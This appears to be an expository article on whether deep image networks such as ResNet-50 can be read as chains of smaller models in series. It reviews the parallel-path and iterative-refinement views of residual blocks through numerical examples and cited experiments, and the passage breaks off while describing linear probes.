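# Interpreting deep networks as chains of smaller models in series

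## What it means to split a network into models in series

A deep neural network is a function that applies many simpler functions in order. An image classifier, for example, turns the pixel values of a photograph into one score for each class on a fixed list, through dozens of intermediate steps whose outputs have no obvious meaning to a person. Researchers often make such a network easier to study by cutting it into a few consecutive pieces and treating each piece as a small model with its own input and output. Some pieces may really behave like separate models, while other cuts only divide a single computation at a convenient place. We can't distinguish these cases by algebra alone.

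### Layers, blocks and stages

The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* defines a feedforward network as a nested function, f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))). Each fᵢ is a layer, which takes a list of numbers and returns another list, and n is the depth of the network. The basic kind of layer computes each output by taking a weighted sum of the inputs, adding a constant, and applying a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input.

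Image networks rely heavily on convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and apply the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. An array of 56×56×256 activations has 56 rows, 56 columns and 256 channels.

Stacking more of these layers stops helping at some point. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the deeper one made more errors (28.54% against 27.94%). It also did worse on the training images. This is odd because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and have its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. To address this, they added residual connections. A residual connection adds the input x of a group of layers to the group's output,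 so that the group computes y = F(x) + x and F only has to supply a correction. With these connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%. A block is a small group of layers that the architecture repeats, and a residual block is one with a residual connection around it.

ResNet-50, the 50-layer member of the same family, is the running example from here on. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual names for the parts of such a network: a stem that does the first processing, a body that does most of the computation, and a head that produces the class scores. The body consists of stages, each a run of blocks that share one image resolution. In ResNet-50, the stem turns a 224×224 colour image into a 56×56 grid. The body has 16 blocks in four stages, and each block has three convolutions: one that reduces the number of channels,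 one that operates on 3×3 neighbourhoods, and one that increases the number of channels again. The head averages each of the body's 2,048 output channels over its grid and computes 1,000 scores from the averages. The 50 layers are one in the stem, 48 in the blocks and one in the head.

| Stage | Blocks | Output size | Numbers in the output | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
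| 1 | 3 | 56×56×256 | 802,816 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 28×28×512 | 401,408 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 6 | 14×14×1024 | 200,704 | 7.1 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 3 | 7×7×2048 | 100,352 | 14.9 | 0.73 |

The block counts and output sizes come from He and colleagues; the other columns are calculated, counting only convolution weights. Stages 1 and 4 have the same number of layers and need about the same amount of computation, but stage 4 has about seventy times as many parameters. Anyone who claims that a network breaks into smaller models therefore has to specify whether "smaller" means fewer layers, fewer parameters or less computation. Some replacements that researchers build to be easier to understand are larger than the original in one respect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) mentions transcoders, models trained to stand in for parts of a language model, whose layers are significantly wider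 than the layers they replace.

The table also shows that a stage's output need not be a summary of its input. The image contains 150,528 numbers (224×224 pixels in three colours), and the first stage outputs more than five times as many.

Designers choose where each stage of a network ends. Radosavovic and colleagues varied the number of blocks and three other settings in each stage, which gave about 10¹⁸ possible networks, and trained samples of 500 to find out which layouts work well. Good networks grew wider from stage to stage. This helps designers build accurate networks, but it gives no reason to expect that a concept or a decision is complete at the end of a stage, where the resolution drops.

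### Why the formula proves nothing

A network cut at k − 1 places can be written as f = g_k ∘ … ∘ g₁, where the circle means "applied to the result of". Each g is a sub-model, the function between two neighbouring cuts, and the activations passed from one sub-model to the next are the interface. ResNet-50 can be written as g₄ ∘ g₃ ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁, with one sub-model per stage, if the first sub-model includes the stem and the last includes the head.

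Every feedforward network satisfies this equation at every cut. ResNet-50 has 17 borders between its stem, its sixteen blocks and its head, so there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 ways to write it as a chain (counting the uncut version), all with the same weights and outputs. Satisfying the equation is not enough to make the pieces models, because all of these chains would then be equally good explanations of the network.

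Engineers use this freedom for reasons unrelated to meaning. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes software that spreads a network too big for one processor over several. The software cuts the list of layers into consecutive cells, choosing the cuts that make the estimated amount of computation in each cell as even as possible. An image classifier with 557 million parameters, trained in four such cells, reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet. The training updates are consistent whatever the number of cells, so the cuts carry no information about what the network learned.

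Even a network with side branches fits the formula. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *torchgpipe* that one only has to sort the operations so that each comes after those it depends on. In their extreme case, a first part produces x¹, a set of middle parts each work on x¹ independently, and a last part combines the results. This becomes a chain if each middle part appends its result to a bundle and passes the whole bundle along. The network is then formally a chain, although no middle part uses another's result. ResNet-50 needs a little of the same bookkeeping when it is cut inside a block, because that cut severs two arrays of activations, the half-finished correction and the saved input that will be added to it. A cut between two blocks severs only one.

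The formula also does not determine what an interface looks like. For any reversible operation T on the activations at a cut, such as reordering the channels, applying T at the end of g₁ and undoing it at the start of g₂ changes both sub-models but not the overall function.

*8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a small example, a network with two hidden units that computes "if x then y else z" from three true-or-false inputs. In a version with hand-picked weights, one hidden unit equals 1 exactly when x and y are both true, and the other equals 1 exactly when x is false and z is true. The output combines them with an "or". A second network of the same shape learned the task from data to within 1% error, but its hidden units are much harder to name. The first takes the values 5.21, 2.74, 2.47 and 0 for the four combinations of x and z and barely depends on y, while the second is large only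 when x and y are both true. Both networks have the form g₂ ∘ g₁ with the cut in the same place, but g₁ is recognizable as a model with an intelligible job only in the hand-picked version. According to the textbook, weights that easy to explain do not arise in practice.

Two networks that both fit the formula can also respond very differently when part of the chain is removed. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) found that deleting a single layer from a trained network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a single block from a residual network usually made no noticeable difference.

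Pirim (2024) points out in *Deep Neural Networks* that feeding the output of one shallow network into another gives only a special case of a network with two hidden layers. If the first shallow network outputs a single number, the second receives only that number. A general deep network has no such bottleneck. In ResNet-50, for example, even the narrowest stage output has 100,352 numbers.

### Series and parallel, sub-models and prefix models

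Parts of a network are in series when each takes the previous part's output as its input. They are in parallel when they all receive the same input and a further step combines their outputs. Much of the literature on "decomposing" networks concerns parallel parts, so its results do not apply directly to parts in series.

For example, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, study decompositions of the form A(m₁(x), …, m_K(x)). Each component mᵢ receives the original input and scores its own set of classes, and a function A merges the scores. They require the merged model to agree with the original near its decision boundaries, where a small change in the input changes the predicted class. Language models mostly met this criterion, but vision models often failed it. This is evidence against splitting a vision network by class, but it doesn't settle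 whether one can be split into stages.

A single layer can also be split into parallel parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which all act on the same layer input and whose outputs are added together. Residual connections blur the distinction between series and parallel, because a chain of residual blocks can also be described as many parallel paths of different lengths.

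A sub-model differs from a prefix model, which is the network from its input up to some cut, with a small classifier attached there. The second sub-model of ResNet-50 maps a 56×56×256 array to a 28×28×512 array, so it neither accepts images nor returns class scores. The prefix model at the same cut consists of the stem, stages 1 and 2 and a new classifier. It takes an image and predicts its class, and its accuracy depends on all of these parts together. If the prefix model at the end of stage 3 is more accurate than the one at the end of stage 2, then stage 3 made the classes easier for that kind of classifier to tell apart. This doesn't show that stage 3 would do anything sensible with a different input.

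### Attribution, baseline and completeness

A common way to explain a model's decision is attribution, which assigns each input, or each internal feature, a share of the credit for the output. The method measures how much the output changes from its value at a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. An attribution is complete if its shares add up to this change.

In a linear model, each input's share of the credit can be calculated exactly. Let f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1, with input (4, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 12 and the baseline output is 1. The first input gets 2 × 4 = 8 and the second gets 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the difference of 11. In general, input i gets its weight times its distance from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the baseline is (3, 0) instead, the shares are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so a statement about credit is incomplete without the baseline.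 For an image, plotting the shares over the picture gives a heatmap.

Nonlinear models have no such obvious division, and chaining them adds the problem of passing credit back through each interface. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives a recursive formula for doing this in any composition of models. The paper proves that if the method used on each model is complete (its term is "efficient"), the shares at every interface add up to the same total. Because the proof holds for any chain, however arbitrary the cuts, a correct total doesn't show that the cuts were well chosen.

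### Four tests of the claim

Saying that the stages of a trained network act as smaller models is a claim about what people can do with those stages. Most of the experiments in the literature fall under four tests.

1. Reading: from the activations at an interface alone, an observer can tell what the network is about to answer, or what it has settled so far. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier, in most cases linear, trained on frozen activations.
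2. Replacement: a smaller model can take over from the stage while the network keeps its outputs. A model trained to reproduce part or all of a network in this way is a surrogate.
3. Separate training or exchange: engineers can train the stage without the rest of the network, or swap it for the corresponding stage of another network. A swap may need a stitching layer, a small trained layer that translates between the two.
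4. Separate explanation: an analyst can explain each stage without reference to the others, and the joined explanations are true of the whole network.

Each test can be passed trivially. Replacing a stage with an exact copy preserves everything, so the replacement has to be smaller. Lee and colleagues encountered the same problem when splitting a model into parallel components. If the only requirement is agreement with the original, a decomposition can pass while barely dividing the model, so they also require the components to differ from one another and to be smaller than the full model. They also warn that two models can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree near the decision boundary. A replacement test that compares accuracies is therefore weaker than one that compares outputs on each input.

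Passing one test does not imply passing another. In particular, information can be readable at an interface without affecting anything later. If a stage copies an input into a spare channel and the next stage multiplies that channel by zero, a probe would still read the input perfectly from the channel. Melander and Alaoui (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found that this distinction matters in real image classifiers. They analysed how much hidden neurons contribute to the output, instead of how active they are, and report causal processes that activations alone cannot reveal.

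A good replacement also need not explain the stage it replaces, since a surrogate can match the stage's outputs by other means. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises this concern, noting that replacement models might learn an entirely different internal structure. Its aim of understanding small parts in isolation and combining the explanations into an account of the whole is close to the fourth test. Replacement does not guarantee exchange either. If we shuffle the channels at the end of stage 2 and undo the shuffle at the start of stage 3, the network behaves exactly as before, and a surrogate for the new stage 2 is no harder to find. But if we put the new stage 2 into the original network, stage 3 receives its channels in the wrong order. A stitching layer would restore the order, so exchange tests with and without one measure different things.

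The fourth test can remain unresolved even when the models are separate by design. Chen and colleagues simulated a bank that feeds a fraud score and a credit score, each the output of its own model, into a third model that predicts whether a customer is a good risk. The parts are separable and the interface consists of two named scores. An explanation of the bank's model alone shows that both scores matter a great deal, but not what they depend on. They found that the fraud score relied on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had missed payments, only after passing the attribution back into the first two models. They also concede that their method does not guarantee implementation invariance, the requirement that two models computing the same function receive the same attribution. Since a single network can be split into thousands of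 different chains, the joined explanation may depend on the choice of splits as well as on the network.

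## Residual blocks as one chain or as many parallel paths

The body of ResNet-50 is laid out as a chain of sixteen blocks, but each block has a residual connection around it, so data can bypass any given block on its way to the output. Some researchers infer that a residual network is a large collection of shallow networks working in parallel. In that case, a stage would not be a model that passes its result to another model, and dividing the network into a series would only be a way to label its parts. Others accept the series but deny that each block does a new job. They think the blocks in a stage repeatedly correct one estimate, and that only the stage as a whole is a meaningful unit.

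### From one chain to 2ⁿ paths

Let y₀ be the input of the first block and fᵢ the correction that block i computes, so that yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). Two blocks in a row give

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

If f₂ is linear, the last term, f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)), splits into f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)). The output then has four terms, one for each way of entering or skipping the two blocks. Every further block doubles the number of terms, because each existing path can either enter the new block or skip it, so a chain of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Veit and colleagues call this the unravelled view of a residual network.

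Three blocks that act on a single number are enough to check the arithmetic. Let each block turn x into x + a·x, with a = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. As a chain, the blocks multiply the input by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.716. The eight paths give the same result:

| Blocks entered | Number of paths | Contribution for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Two | 3 | 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11 |
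| Three | 1 | 0.006 |
| Total | 8 | 1.716 |

Deleting the middle block removes four of the eight paths, but the output only falls by one sixth, to 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43. Without residual connections, the three blocks would multiply the input by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, which is the contribution of the longest path alone. Deleting the middle block would then increase the output fivefold, to 0.03. The order of the blocks does not affect the output in this example, because multiplication can be done in any order.

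By the same count, ResNet-50 has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths. Skipping a correction can still change the activations, because the number of channels changes at the start of each stage and the shortcut there applies a small convolution instead of copying its input. For each stage, half of the paths skip the first correction and go through this convolution.

### Why nonlinear paths do not simply add

The split into separate terms fails for real blocks because they are nonlinear. Suppose two blocks each turn z into z + 0.1z². An input of 1 becomes 1.1 after the first block and 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.21 = 1.221 after the second. The four separate paths contribute 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, which add up to 1.201. The missing 0.02 arises because the second block squares the sum of the input and the first correction, which produces a term that multiplies the two together.

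*Wider or Deeper* (Wu, Shen and van den Hengel, 2016) disputes the claim that residual networks are exponentially large ensembles, or groups of models whose outputs are averaged or added. Each block in the chain adds one correction to a running total. Two nonlinear blocks therefore give three terms (the input, the first correction and the second correction), and the number of terms grows by one with each block instead of doubling. The members of such an ensemble are also far from independent, since the second correction depends on everything the first block did.

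In Veit and colleagues' formula, each later block acts on the sum of the input and the earlier blocks' outputs. Their 2ⁿ paths are routes through a diagram, and they say residual networks behave like ensembles but are not ensembles in the strict sense.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what the terms look like when blocks are nonlinear. Their Residual Expansion Theorem concerns a network with three parts: an encoder that turns the input into activations z, a tower of n blocks of the form z + λFᵢ(z), and a decoder that computes weighted sums plus constants. The number λ scales all corrections up or down. The theorem states that the output of the tower is

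z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms of order λ³ and higher.

Here F′ⱼ(z) is the derivative of block j's correction at z, a matrix describing how the correction responds to small changes in its input. In the example with squares, λ is 0.1 and the derivative of z² at 1 is 2, so the second-order term is 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02, about the amount that the separate paths missed. The expansion up to second order gives 1.22, within 0.001 of the true value.

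The first-order part of the formula is fully parallel, because every Fᵢ receives the same input z and the decoder adds the results. If the corrections are tiny, the parallel description is nearly exact. The second-order part does not fit that description. Each of its terms describes how block j's response shifts when block i adds a small change to z, whereas in Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)) block j would receive only block i's output.

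The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to an ordinary ResNet. All blocks must have the same width, so it covers at most a run of consecutive blocks within one stage. The proof uses derivatives, but ReLU has no derivative at zero, and the original ResNets apply another ReLU after each addition. Most importantly, the later terms are negligible only if λ is small, and a standard ResNet has λ = 1. Dherin and Munn describe greater depth as mathematically equivalent to a larger ensemble. This fits the terms they count, but it doesn't make those terms independent models.

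Dherin and Munn's experiments also suggest that the terms in which blocks act on one another are useful. The number of terms of order k grows roughly as nᵏ, so deep networks need a way to keep their outputs from exploding. This is usually batch normalization, which brings each channel to a standard mean and spread. They tried small values of λ instead, training networks of constant width on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. At 1,000 layers, λ = 1/n gave 81.5% accuracy, λ = 1/√n gave 86.8%, and the ordinary λ = 1 with batch normalization gave 88.3%. They suspect that λ = 1/n suppresses the higher orders too much, since the contribution of order k then shrinks like 1/k!, which leaves little beyond the average of single-block models.

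### Deleting and reordering blocks

Experiments from 2016 made the parallel reading popular. Veit and colleagues trained a 15-layer VGG network (an older design without residual connections) and a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, both on CIFAR-10. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that the remaining layers would still fit together after any one was removed. After training, they deleted one layer or block at a time and measured the error without retraining. In the residual network, they removed only the block's correction and kept its shortcut. The VGG network fell to chance level (90% error with ten classes), while the residual network mostly kept its accuracy. A 200-layer residual network with 66 blocks behaved similarly on ImageNet.

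Veit and colleagues then deleted several blocks at once, and the error rate rose smoothly with the number deleted, as it does when models are removed from an ensemble. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is wrong). The error rate was then around 20%, up from about 6% for the intact network, though they consider the decline up to this point slight. After twenty deletions, performance dropped severely. When they swapped random pairs of blocks, the error rate also rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

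They also asked which paths matter for training. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, the rates at which the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) changes with each weight or activation. The split into 2ⁿ paths is exact for gradients. The derivative of each block is a matrix I + Jᵢ, where I comes from the shortcut and Jᵢ from the correction, and a product of these matrices expands just as (1 + 0.1)(1 + 0.2)(1 + 0.3) does.

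More than 95% of the paths through a 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Veit and colleagues sampled paths of each length and measured how much gradient reached the input, taking 1,000 measurements per length. The amount fell roughly exponentially with path length. They multiplied it by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check that long paths are unnecessary, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each training step. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

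The multiplication is only approximate because gradients from different paths can cancel when added. More importantly, a short gradient path differs from a shallow network because each Jᵢ on it depends on the activations at block i, which all the earlier blocks helped produce.

Wu and colleagues drew a conclusion from the short paths that supports the series interpretation. If gradients fade after about seventeen blocks, the last blocks of a much deeper network send almost no training signal back to the first ones through their corrections. The early blocks then only supply preprocessed features to the last ones, and the network is trained partly as a stack of shallower models, each on top of the one before. Wu and colleagues regarded this as a defect and built a wider network with seventeen residual blocks, which outperformed the 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

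In the deletion experiments, removing the downsampling blocks, which reduce the resolution at the start of a new stage, did the most harm. The extra harm was modest on CIFAR-10, and these blocks also tended to matter more than the rest on ImageNet. The number of paths lost cannot explain the difference, because deleting any block removes exactly half of the paths, so something else about the start of a stage must make these blocks matter more.

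A natural explanation is that the first block of a stage creates features that the later blocks rely on. If so, the border between two stages would be a better place to cut than a border inside a stage, but this would not make the stage a self-contained model. Veit and colleagues removed single blocks, not whole stages, and a block can be important to the rest of the network without forming a unit with the rest of its stage. Removing a downsampling block could also do more harm simply because these blocks make larger corrections, just as removing the block with a = 0.3 in the numerical example does more harm than removing the one with a = 0.1.

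### Blocks that refine one estimate

In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) treated stages as the natural units. In their account, the first block of a stage produces a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks improve the estimate without changing what the features stand for. A new level of description begins only with the next stage. For instance, if the first block detects simple shapes, the rest of the stage also works on simple shapes.

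This view explains the same experiments without treating the network as an ensemble. A later block can still work after its predecessor is removed because it receives the same features, only less accurately estimated. Blocks within a stage can swap places because they all read and write the same features. Greff and colleagues point out that the reordering experiment swapped blocks only within a stage, since blocks from different stages cannot take each other's places.

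To make the idea testable, Greff and colleagues wrote aₖ for a feature's value after block k and A for the value the stage is moving towards. A block preserves the feature's identity if the difference aₖ − A averages zero over the images. The corrections within a stage must then also average zero. They measured the difference in ResNet-50 on 5,000 validation images. In the first three stages, its average was close to zero after every block, and its spread shrank from block to block. In stage 4, the blocks underestimated the final values, which they interpreted as a weak link in the architecture.

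A zero average is a weak requirement, though. A block that added 5 to a feature for half of the images and subtracted 5 for the other half would satisfy it while changing the feature greatly for every image. Batch normalization also encourages corrections with a mean near zero, whatever the block has learned. The shrinking spread is better evidence, as are pictures of what individual channels respond to. Greff and colleagues reproduce an example from Chu, Yang and Tadinada. For one channel in stage 1 of a ResNet-50, the nine image patches that activated it most after the first block showed three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections, so the channel had become more selective without switching to a different subject.

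Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more specific meaning. Let L(h) be the loss if the final classifier read the activations h directly, skipping any remaining blocks. When a block adds a small correction F(h), the loss changes by approximately F(h) · ∂L/∂h, the dot product of the correction and the gradient, so it falls if the correction points against the gradient. These changes add up over all blocks, so training encourages each block to move the activations slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Each block then resembles one step of gradient descent, but it adjusts the activations for a single image, whereas training adjusts the weights.

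They measured the direction of the corrections in four residual networks on CIFAR-10. The cosine between correction and gradient is −1 for a step straight downhill and 0 for a step sideways. It was negative for all blocks, and more so for later ones. In the last blocks of a 110-layer network it was around −0.1, an angle of about 96 degrees, so most of each correction went sideways. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the negative cosine, because two random directions among the 4,096 activations of that stage would typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero.

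The same experiments help to explain why the first block of a stage matters. Two of the four networks had convolutions in the shortcuts between stages, as ResNet-50 does. In the other two, the first block changed the activations by up to twice their size, and deleting it was catastrophic. Later blocks made steadily smaller corrections and were mostly dispensable. This held even for a network that halved its resolution twice by averaging neighbouring values. In the networks with convolutions in the shortcuts, no single deletion was so damaging. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that those convolutions create most of the new features, and that blocks take over this role only when the convolutions are missing.

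A stage border is therefore meaningful if the network builds new features there, not merely because the resolution drops. This also points to a gap in the deletion experiments of Veit and colleagues, who left the shortcuts untouched, including any convolutions in them. If those convolutions create the new features, the experiments never removed the step essential to interpreting the network as a series.

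If later blocks all perform the same kind of refinement, it should be possible to run one of them again. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of the 110-layer network 20 additional times, scaling down its output to keep the values from growing too large. Training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but test loss rose. Accuracy on test images near the decision boundary improved from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain amounts to about five of the 10,000 test images.

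They also trained a version of the network in which the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared weights. This worked badly until they gave each repetition its own batch normalization, which brought the error down to 6.62%. A 38-layer network with the same number of parameters had an error of 6.99%, and the original 110-layer network, with three times as many parameters, had an error of 6.13%. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, sharing raised the error more, from 27.54% to 29.94%, and the 38-layer network did slightly better than the shared one. The later blocks therefore perform similar but not identical computations.

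### Two recent studies

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, asked whether a mixture of short and long paths is valuable in itself or only makes training easier. It is hard to answer this by training networks with and without residual connections from scratch, because deep networks without them have numerical problems that residual networks avoid. They therefore started from a fully trained network and reshaped it.

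One experiment started with RepVGG-A2, a 23-layer network without shortcuts around its nonlinear steps, which reaches 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet. It replaced each ReLU with a version that has an adjustable slope for negative inputs. At slope 0 this is an ordinary ReLU, and at slope 1 it is linear and passes every number through unchanged. A penalty during ten further rounds of training pushed the slopes towards 1. In one version each channel had its own slope, so some channels in a layer could become linear while others stayed nonlinear. This produces paths of different depths, much as in a ResNet. In the other version all channels in a layer shared one slope, so every path had the same depth.

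The two versions were compared at equal average depth, measured as the number of nonlinear steps on a path. Above an average depth of about 12, they were equally accurate. Below that, the version with mixed depths was more accurate, and its lead grew as the networks became shallower. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 over five runs with longer training. The networks with mixed depths developed a distribution of path lengths similar to that of standard ResNets, although the procedure didn't require it.

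One slope per channel allows finer choices about which nonlinearities to remove, which might explain the gap between the versions. To test this, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand repeated the experiment with a 56-layer ResNet and a copy without shortcuts. The difference in fineness is the same for both networks, but the gap mostly vanished for the ResNet at average depths above 4 and remained large for the copy. This suggests that path lengths cause the gap. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand acknowledge that networks trained from scratch might behave differently. They also show that one cannot in general rewrite a residual network as a plain network of the same width and depth, and their simple rewriting needs twice the width.

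The mixture of path lengths therefore seems to matter for what a network can learn, but this doesn't show that the paths compute separate answers. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do more directly, by switching blocks off in every possible combination. They ran all 256 combinations of ResNet-18's 8 blocks on 10,000 ImageNet images, and all 65,536 combinations of ResNet-34's 16 blocks on 1,000 images. As in the earlier deletion experiments, switching a block off removed its correction and kept the shortcut.

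Simple combinations of the reduced networks' outputs do not resemble the full network's output, although at least one should if each reduced network contributed independently. The summed class scores from all 256 versions of ResNet-18 were about 79 times as large as the full network's scores. Averaging corrected the scale, but the average picked the same class as the full network for only 0.6% of images. For ResNet-34, no simple combination agreed with the full network on more than 2.5% of images.

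Yan and colleagues replaced the sum with an exact decomposition that removes double counting. The contribution of a single block is the output with only that block on, minus the output with all blocks off. The contribution of a pair is whatever remains after subtracting the baseline and both single contributions, and so on for larger groups. In general, for a set S of blocks,

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

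where v(T) is the output with only the blocks in T switched on. For the first two blocks of the numerical example, the outputs are 1 with both off, 1.1 and 1.2 with one on, and 1.32 with both on. The pair contributes 1.32 − 1.1 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.02, the same as the path through both blocks. The decomposition thus extends the idea of a path to nonlinear blocks. All contributions together always add up to the full output, but this holds for any function of on/off switches and so is no evidence about ResNets.

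Yan and colleagues squared the contribution of each group of blocks and added up the squares by group size. In ResNet-18, the total was highest for groups of five blocks, and groups of up to three accounted for only 14% of it. In ResNet-34, it was highest for groups of ten. They conclude that short paths do not mean simple interactions. In the numerical example, by contrast, single blocks account for 97% of the total.

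This rules out small corrections that nearly add, but it is weaker evidence for organized interaction among five or ten blocks. The formula for a group of k blocks adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so irregularities accumulate in large groups. If the 256 outputs for an image were unrelated random numbers with equal spread, the average group size, weighted by the squared contributions, would be 5.3 for 8 blocks and 10.7 for 16. Yan and colleagues measured 5.0 and 9.9. In ResNet-18, groups of four to six blocks would account for 72% of the total squared contributions by chance, and they found 71.6%. Most of the combinations also switch off several of only eight blocks, which may give the remaining blocks inputs unlike any they received in training.

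Comparing images gives better evidence of structure. The groups with the largest contributions overlapped more for two images of the same class than for images of different classes, and this difference almost disappeared when Yan and colleagues shuffled the class labels. They call this soft routing, meaning that the network runs every block on every image, but its output depends on different combinations of blocks for different images. Part of the effect comes from the measurement, because they tracked the score of the predicted class, and two images of the same class usually have the same predicted class. When they used all 1,000 class scores, the difference in overlap for ResNet-18 fell from 0.125 to 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the important combinations were common to all images.

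They also scaled down the corrections of the trained networks, which moves them towards the range where Dherin and Munn's expansion is accurate. In ResNet-18, the average group size fell from 5.0 to 1.1 when the corrections shrank to a tenth of their normal size, but by then the network no longer behaved like the original. Only 73% of its predictions stayed the same with corrections at 80% of their normal size, and only 5% did at half size, so a trained ResNet-18 does not operate in the range where its blocks are nearly parallel.

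These results are compatible with Veit and colleagues' finding that a block can be deleted without harm. Deleting one block from the full network removes every group that contains it, and the large positive and negative contributions of those groups can cancel. Veit and colleagues also used networks of 54 and 66 blocks, where a single block matters less than in a network of eight.

### Observations that separate the readings

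Deleting one block, or swapping two within a stage, can show only that blocks do not each build a new set of features. The parallel and refinement readings both predict mild damage, so choosing between them requires observations for which their predictions differ.

| Observation | Each block builds new features | Parallel paths | Refinement within a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one block | Severe damage anywhere | Mild damage anywhere | Severe damage only where new features begin |
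| Switching off many combinations of blocks | Outputs do not add | Outputs nearly add | Outputs add only if corrections are small |
| Direction of successive corrections | No fixed relation | Largely unrelated | Related, and downhill in the loss |
| Running a late block again | Damage | No particular benefit | Improvement |

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) applied tests of this kind to language models, which also consist of residual blocks. They distinguish layers that build new abstractions, layers that approximate a smooth process in small steps, and layers that act as an ensemble of similar estimators whose errors partly cancel. Neighbouring layers should push the activations in similar directions if they approximate a smooth process, whereas their errors should be largely unrelated if they act as an ensemble.

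One study measured how far each layer of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, turned the list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). The first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, while the middle layers made small and similar turns for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, the average turn in the middle layers was inversely proportional to the number of layers, so deeper models split the work into smaller steps. If the extra layers added new levels of abstraction, deeper models should instead keep the early steps of shallower ones and add further steps. The corrections of neighbouring layers were only weakly related, which is evidence for an ensemble rather than a smooth process.

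Liu and colleagues did not consider this decisive on its own, because nobody knows how closely related the corrections should be in a real smooth process. They therefore looked at how the error falls with depth. In about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models, the depth-dependent part of the loss fell roughly as 1 over the number of layers, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. In small artificial networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one, the exponent was near 1 for irregular targets. For smooth targets, it was also about 1 early in training but later rose to 3. An exponent near 1 is therefore consistent with either averaging or a smooth process that the network hasn't finished learning.

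An ensemble in this sense still works in series, because each layer receives the running total of the layers before it. The results are also compatible with distinct jobs at the two ends of the network, where Liu and colleagues found large turns at every model size. They can't settle the question for image classifiers, whose stages differ in resolution and width, whereas the middle layers of a language model share one format. In ResNets, the large early changes and the convolutions between stages are reasons to divide the network at those points, while a cut between two late blocks of the same stage mostly separates an estimate from a slightly better one.

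## Reading a decision out of each stage

To find out what a network has computed by the end of each stage, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, at each interface and measure how often it predicts the correct class. Accuracy usually rises with depth, but each value shouldn't be treated as the accuracy of a decision made by that stage, because the probe's output depends on the whole network before the cut, on how the probe was trained and on the task it was trained for.

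### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the standard procedure. For ResNet-50 it goes as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that later steps cannot change its weights.
2. Choose a cut, for example the border after stage 2, and run labelled images through the network up to that point.
3. Pool each channel over its grid, which turns the 28×28×512 activations into a list h of 512 numbers.
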